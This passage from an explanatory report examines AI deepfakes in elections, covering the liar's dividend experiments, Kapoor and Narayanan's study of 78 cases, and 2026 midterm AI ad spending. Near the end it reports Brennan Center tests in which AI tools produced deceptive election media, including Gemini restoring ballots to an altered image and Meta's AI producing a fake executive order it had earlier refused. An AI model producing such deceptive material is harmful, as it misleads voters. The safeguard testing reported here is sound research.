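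Farid ran the photograph through two computer models and found no evidence of manipulation either. He told Joffe-Block (2024), in *Why false claims that a picture of a Kamala Harris rally...*, that the distorted hands some users pointed to came from a low-resolution copy. The crowd's missing reflection on Harris's plane, another supposed clue, was due to the plane being angled away from them. When a reporter asked Trump about the claim three days later, he answered, "Well I can't say what was there, who was there".

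Jackson and Conroy noted that Trump was denying evidence of his opponent's popularity, whereas the usual account of the liar's dividend involves escaping blame for something one has done. The case shows that a politician can make such a claim even when thousands of witnesses contradict it, but nobody measured how many voters Trump persuaded. Mert Bayar, a researcher at the University of Washington, thought the claim probably resonated with people who already believed that Democrats had stolen the 2020 election.

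A case from Sudan gives some idea of how an audience reacts when a politician dismisses real evidence as fake, although it did not involve an election. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol said that a leaked recording of him and two other men was AI-generated, but it was authentic. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, classified 105 of the most-liked comments on Ardol's statement. Ninety-six expressed distrust of it and only two accepted it. Many commenters argued that AI could not yet imitate the overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang, an argument that gets weaker as voice cloning improves. Others cited Ardol's bad reputation. The denial seems to have failed in this case, although popular comments on one post are not a sample of Sudanese opinion.

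### What the experiments found

Schiff and colleagues tested the liar's dividend in five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched real incidents in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, made offensive or embarrassing remarks. In most experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician. Others read an invented statement that dismissed the evidence, either by stressing how hard it is to know what is true or by blaming political opponents. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

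When the scandal appeared as text, denials that stressed uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations, and denials that blamed opponents raised it by 0.21 (a standard deviation measures how widely the answers vary). In the February 2021 experiment, 44 percent of participants who saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who read a denial. Even supporters of the other party moved somewhat in the politician's favor.

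Video was much harder to deny. Schiff and colleagues tried both kinds of statement in two experiments, and three of the four tests showed no significant gain in support. The exception was in November 2022, just after the midterm elections, when blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

This matters for the warning about AI because the politicians alleged a deepfake only in the video tests. In the text tests they called the story false and misleading, which a politician could have done long before AI. In a further experiment, this kind of claim did better than an apology, by 0.10 standard deviations, but not significantly better than a plain denial. Schiff and colleagues acknowledged that the liar's dividend may therefore be no larger today than in the past.

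The denials did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence, though trust was already low. The experiments therefore offer little support for Hsu's warning of a society of skeptics, at least after a single lie. A fact-check seemed to remove the politician's gain, though the gain in that test was small even without one.

*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports a newer experiment that found a dividend for video. The researchers showed 182 German-speaking participants, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words. Participants were asked to imagine seeing it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology or a false statement that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07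 after the deepfake claim, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. Participants who read the deepfake claim were also more inclined to think the video had been manipulated.

The result conflicts less with the earlier one than it seems to, because the two studies used different comparisons. Schiff and colleagues compared deepfake claims with silence, whereas Grohmann and colleagues compared them with an apology, which confirms the accusation. Part of the gap may come from the harm that confessing does to a politician. In their analysis, only about a sixth of the difference was explained by the belief that the video was manipulated. The participants also did not know the politicians and could not vote for them.

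People may dismiss real evidence as fake without a politician suggesting it. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) found in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* that participants often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal.

In a real campaign, the denial may come days after the scandal, and opponents and reporters will answer it, so the dividend could be smaller than in an experiment where participants see the scandal and the denial almost together. It could also be larger, because a sitting politician has loyal supporters and friendly media who can repeat the claim for weeks, and Schiff and colleagues used former politicians to avoid influencing real votes. The experiments also measured what people said in a survey, not how they voted. Neither team tested denials of audio on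 its own, which is the kind of evidence Ardol tried to dismiss and which Hsu considered among the hardest to identify as AI.

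## How much the fakes mattered

In Hsu's January 2024 story with Thompson and Myers, James Lindsay of the Council on Foreign Relations was more skeptical. He thought that AI was one threat among many and that older ways of misleading people still worked. On this view, AI fakes could still do some damage, but if an old photograph with a false caption fools people just as well, rules against AI fakes would leave most of the problem in place. By the end of 2024, researchers had a year of elections to test this view against.

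### The study of 78 cases

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, did so in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They examined every entry in WIRED magazine's database of known political uses of AI in the 2024 elections worldwide and judged whether anyone meant to deceive. If so, they estimated what similar content would have cost without AI. Despite the title, some entries are not deepfakes, including chatbots that answered election questions wrongly and a consulting firm that used AI to write candidates' speeches.

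Kapoor and Narayanan found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. These included 19 of the 22 cases of campaign material, in which candidates or their supporters apparently wanted to improve the material, not deceive voters. A California candidate with laryngitis, for example, typed messages at meetings with voters and openly had a voice clone read them out. Another four cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception. They had first written that most of the uses were not deceptive, and later corrected this to half.

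They estimated that none of the deceptive cases would have cost more than a few hundred dollars to reproduce without AI. A voice actor who can imitate Biden charges about $200 an hour, only a little more than the cloned voice in the New Hampshire robocall cost. AI probably did save time on the robocall, and an impersonator might have refused the job. The estimate is less convincing for operations that need hundreds of articles or fake accounts, because small savings on each one add up.

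However, WIRED's database would not include a fake that fooled everyone, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that many entries might be missing. The German Marshall Fund's list, which starts in September 2023, has 133 entries. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a Swiss-based organization of scientists, counted 215 incidents in 50 countries in *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025). Its researchers worked largely from media coverage, according to an IPIE press release (2025), so they would also have missed whatever journalists missed.

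Some campaigns had reason to hide even legitimate uses of AI. The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn't* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times story from that August, draws on interviews with 23 technology companies. Three said campaigns would buy their AI tools only if the public never found out. The reprint has no byline, so there is no basis for attributing this skeptical story to Hsu.

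### What AI adds to cheap fakes

Fact-checkers found far more cheap fakes than AI fakes in 2024. Among the false claims it documented about the US election, the News Literacy Project, an American education group, found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content. One video used actors to falsely accuse Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run, and another slowed down her speech so that she seemed to slur. An Indian fact-checking organization reviewed roughly ten times as many cheap fakes and conventionally edited clips as deepfakes. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one.

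These ratios count items, not views, so they don't show which kind of fake reached more people. They may also be too high, because old photographs are often easier to trace than cloned voices are to identify. But it still seems safe to say that cheap fakes were more common, because the two kinds would have been equally common in the United States only if fact-checkers had missed six AI fakes for every one they found and had missed no cheap fakes.

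Kapoor and Narayanan explain this by the demand for misinformation. People readily accept a false story that fits what they already believe, so its maker doesn't need sophisticated tools. People on the other side are hard to convince however good the fake is. Extra fakes also compete for the attention of the same small group of partisans. They also argue that AI makes false stories easier to produce but not easier to get in front of people, which is the harder part.

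Foreign operatives seem to have learned something similar. According to the Atlantic Council (2024), Microsoft's analysts reported in August 2024 that nearly all the groups they watched had tried to use AI content in their operations, but some had since gone back to simpler manipulation. The Atlantic Council added that audiences treated most deepfakes more like memes than credible evidence.

A case from October 2026 seems to weaken the claim about distribution. Ahmed described an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 false news stories for small and medium-sized outlets around the world. OpenAI detected and stopped it, but outlets had already published some of the stories. By fooling editors, the operatives reached existing audiences and didn't have to build their own. Human writers could have tried this too, though probably more slowly and, in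 a foreign language, with more mistakes.

Kapoor and Narayanan also point to earlier false alarms, over OpenAI's language model GPT-2 in 2019 and Meta's LLaMA in 2023. As early as 1912, American legislators considered a bill against editing photographs without the subject's consent. This history is a reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster, but the tools have kept improving, and the same warnings could be right about a much better system.

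### Whether votes moved

Simon and Altay (2025) addressed the question in *Don't Panic (Yet)* using research on political persuasion. Campaigns, parties and interest groups spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 US elections, but studies keep finding that political advertising has small effects. Researchers who combined the results of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. They then ran nine experiments of their own, which also averaged zero. In another experiment, researchers removed political ads from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout or on how favorably people viewed the candidates.

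Simon and Altay's explanation is that party loyalty, identity and personal circumstances shape most votes long before a campaign begins. People adjust their beliefs when they get new information, but usually only a little. Fact-checks, for instance, reliably correct false beliefs but hardly change how people feel about a candidate. A deepfake could therefore deceive a voter completely without changing their vote.

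This argument is strong for general elections in democracies, the systems Simon and Altay set out to cover. It may not apply as well to a primary, where all the candidates belong to one party and voters can't rely on party loyalty. A fake recording also differs from an ordinary ad because listeners take it as evidence rather than a sales pitch. An average effect near zero can also include small effects that matter in a very close race. For example, an eight-month social media campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters slightly changed turnout.

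Most assessments of 2024 found no election that AI had demonstrably changed. Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research center, wrote that people had used AI maliciously in most major elections, but that there was "a lack of evidence that it measurably affected any election results" (quoted in Tech Brew, 2024). The Brennan Center, which had been among those warning about AI before the vote, conceded in *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections* that the worst-case scenarios had not come true. Nobody had the data to rule out smaller effects, especially from fakes that spread partly through private messages, as the Slovak recording did.

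Thompson and Myers, Hsu's usual co-authors, reached a darker conclusion in *AI is starting to wear down democracy* (2025), a Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer. They called Romania's presidential election "the first major election in which AI played a decisive role in the outcome". Romanian officials said that a Russian influence operation using AI had tainted the first round in 2024. A court annulled the result, and Romanians voted again in 2025.

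"Decisive" is hard to justify on the evidence Thompson and Myers give. The annulment changed the outcome, but it doesn't show how many votes the operation moved or how much of the operation depended on AI. Their main source, the Romanian professor Madalina Botan, was most impressed by how quickly the operators had made a piece of content go viral, which is a matter of distribution rather than forgery. If AI did help with distribution, though, Romania is a better counterexample to Kapoor and Narayanan than any deepfake.

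Another reply is that the warnings worked. PolitiFact reported after the 2024 election that Meta had required advertisers to disclose AI in political ads, TikTok had labeled some AI content automatically, and OpenAI had banned political campaigning with its tools and blocked images of real people. One researcher told PolitiFact that public and official attention "did matter". This is plausible, but 2024 alone can't confirm it, because we don't know how the same elections would have gone without the precautions.

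### What counts as impact

Thompson and Myers also cited IPIE's finding that AI had played a harmful role in 69 percent of the incidents it documented, while candidates used AI for their own campaigns in 25 percent. Kapoor and Narayanan found deception in only half of their cases. The two databases and their definitions differ. Kapoor and Narayanan's non-deceptive cases include a pornographic deepfake of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and hateful Facebook ads by Germany's far-right party. Such material can be cruel or dangerous even if nobody believes it is genuine.

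Vote totals would not show the harm done to candidates who are harassed with deepfakes. *Harmful Hallucinations*, by McKay, Tenove and colleagues, treats such harassment as a threat to democracy, alongside deception and polluted information. A candidate who finds herself in fake pornography is harmed even if she wins, and another person may decide not to run. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that non-consensual images and the liar's dividend are real dangers, but they left both out because they were studying political misinformation.

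A fake may hurt someone's reputation even among people who know it is fake. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told Axios that viewers who see a public figure do something bad in a fake might still have "negative emotions about them." She also said that constant vigilance is tiring and can lead people to assume that content is fake until someone proves otherwise.

Damage to public trust is harder to attribute to AI. Thompson and Myers wrote that the technology was undermining faith in elections, and both Stockwell and the Brennan Center said much the same, even though they had found no effect on results. But many other things also lower trust in elections and the media, including lies that politicians tell without using AI. Simon and Altay worry that alarming talk about AI could itself lower trust in democracy, though that effect of the coverage would be no easier to measure. IFES, which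 supports elections around the world, argued in *Brave New Ballot* that the early findings did not justify less vigilance, partly because so much synthetic content was now circulating.

### Hsu's interview of March 2026

Hsu returned to the subject in her interview with Glueck, which The New York Times published on or shortly before March 13, 2026. The blog Choosing Democracy copied it that day in *A I and Electoral Politics* (2026), under the headline "The age of eerie A.I. political ads is here". By then, anonymous forgeries were no longer the typical example. The Senate Republicans' campaign arm had released a video in which a fake James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for Senate in Texas, read his old tweets aloud. The same group had used a deepfake of Senator Chuck Schumer the previous October.

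The Talarico video is difficult to classify. Talarico had written the posts, but he had never read them aloud on camera. The video carried the words "AI-generated" in the lower right-hand corner, in small type that The Express Tribune (2026) described as easy to miss.

Campaigns had mostly avoided this sort of thing in 2024. When an Ohio congressional candidate tried an AI caller that introduced itself as an "artificial intelligence volunteer", nearly everyone hung up within seconds, according to The Star. Hsu thought the Trump administration's AI memes and altered pictures had since made candidates less cautious. A policy specialist quoted by PolitiFact called the administration's example a "normalizing force".

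Hsu called AI "an equal-opportunity technology" and gave Democratic examples. Jesse Jackson Jr., who was running for Congress in Illinois, released an ad in which former Representative Bobby Rush endorsed him. Cancer had weakened Rush's vocal cords, so the ad used AI to enhance his voice. This is very different from putting words in an opponent's mouth, although another Democrat had used a fake video to mock Representative Elise Stefanik of New York. In a school board race near Columbus, Ohio, three Republican-endorsed men published AI clips of their three female opponents saying outrageous things, and the men lost. Hsu noted that people disagreed about whether the clips were dangerous or just a joke.

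Hsu was pessimistic about defenses. She said the technology was improving too fast for detection services or legislation to keep up, and she found it increasingly hard to score well on the quizzes Thompson made to test whether readers could spot AI content. Most of the 26 state laws she counted either required disclosure or barred deepfakes just before an election. Some politicians were recording every event they attended so they would have the real version if a fake appeared. This is sensible, but it can't disprove a faked private conversation like the one in Slovakia.

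### The midterms of November 2026

Hsu told Glueck that she would not be surprised to see AI ads more often in the midterms, which turned out to be an understatement. In early October, Franz and Ridout (2026) published *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*. Ten days later, Greenwood (2026) reported in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 ads. Spending finally reached $187 million, according to Deck (2026) in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. That was more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 cycle, which implies that campaigns spent at most about $62,000 then.

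The comparison exaggerates the change somewhat. The fakes that worried people in 2024 mostly spread as free posts, which don't appear in advertising totals. The 2026 count also includes ads that were only partly made with AI, and not all of those were deepfakes. But campaigns have clearly shifted toward using AI openly. Hsu said both parties had the technology, but Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the ads.

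Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos carried no label disclosing the use of AI. Franz and Ridout blamed the patchwork of state laws. Some of the precautions of 2024 were also gone, because Meta and X had replaced professional fact-checking with notes written by users.

In tests of AI tools that year, described by Ahmed, the Brennan Center found that the remaining safeguards were uneven. Six chatbots consistently refused to endorse false election claims in text, even under pressure. But every tool the researchers asked for deceptive media produced something convincing, including a scene of a person stuffing ballots into a drop box and a fake federal memo about millions of ineligible voters. When a tool from the video company Runway replaced the ballots in one scene with ordinary mail, the researchers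 gave the picture to Google's Gemini, which put the ballots back.

A retest in October gave mixed results. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures. Meta's AI, which had refused in April to make a fake executive order on mail voting, now produced one, though with some garbled text. ChatGPT had improved and now answered such requests with cartoons. Chatbots still failed to recognize AI images after a California law began requiring companies to offer free detection tools. These tests show how easily someone could make a fake, which Kapoor and Narayanan would not dispute, but they don't show that anyone believed one.

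The midterms partly tested the idea that precautions had prevented harm in 2024, because there were fewer safeguards and far more AI ads. Javaid (2026) still concluded for NPR, in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, that the ads had not swayed voters. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his Senate race. The test was only partial because most of the money spent on AI ads went to ads from identifiable campaigns and groups, whereas the precautions of 2024 were also meant to stop anonymous forgers.

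Talarico's victory is weak evidence by itself, since he might have won by more without the fakes. Republicans also lost races at every level, so little can be learned about AI ads from the defeat of a candidate who used them. Some of the ads may even have hurt their sponsors. FiftyPlusOne, a site that analyzes elections, reported growing evidence that AI campaign ads can backfire. It noted that Andrew Cuomo was criticized for AI ads against Zohran Mamdani in the 2025 New York mayoral race, which Mamdani won.

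Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had much left to try. In *Postmortem of AI ads* (2026), Javaid added that the data AI companies gathered during the campaign would help them aim future ads at very specific audiences. Simon and Altay had found that AI-driven targeting had limited effects in earlier campaigns, so more data may not help the strategists as much as they hope.
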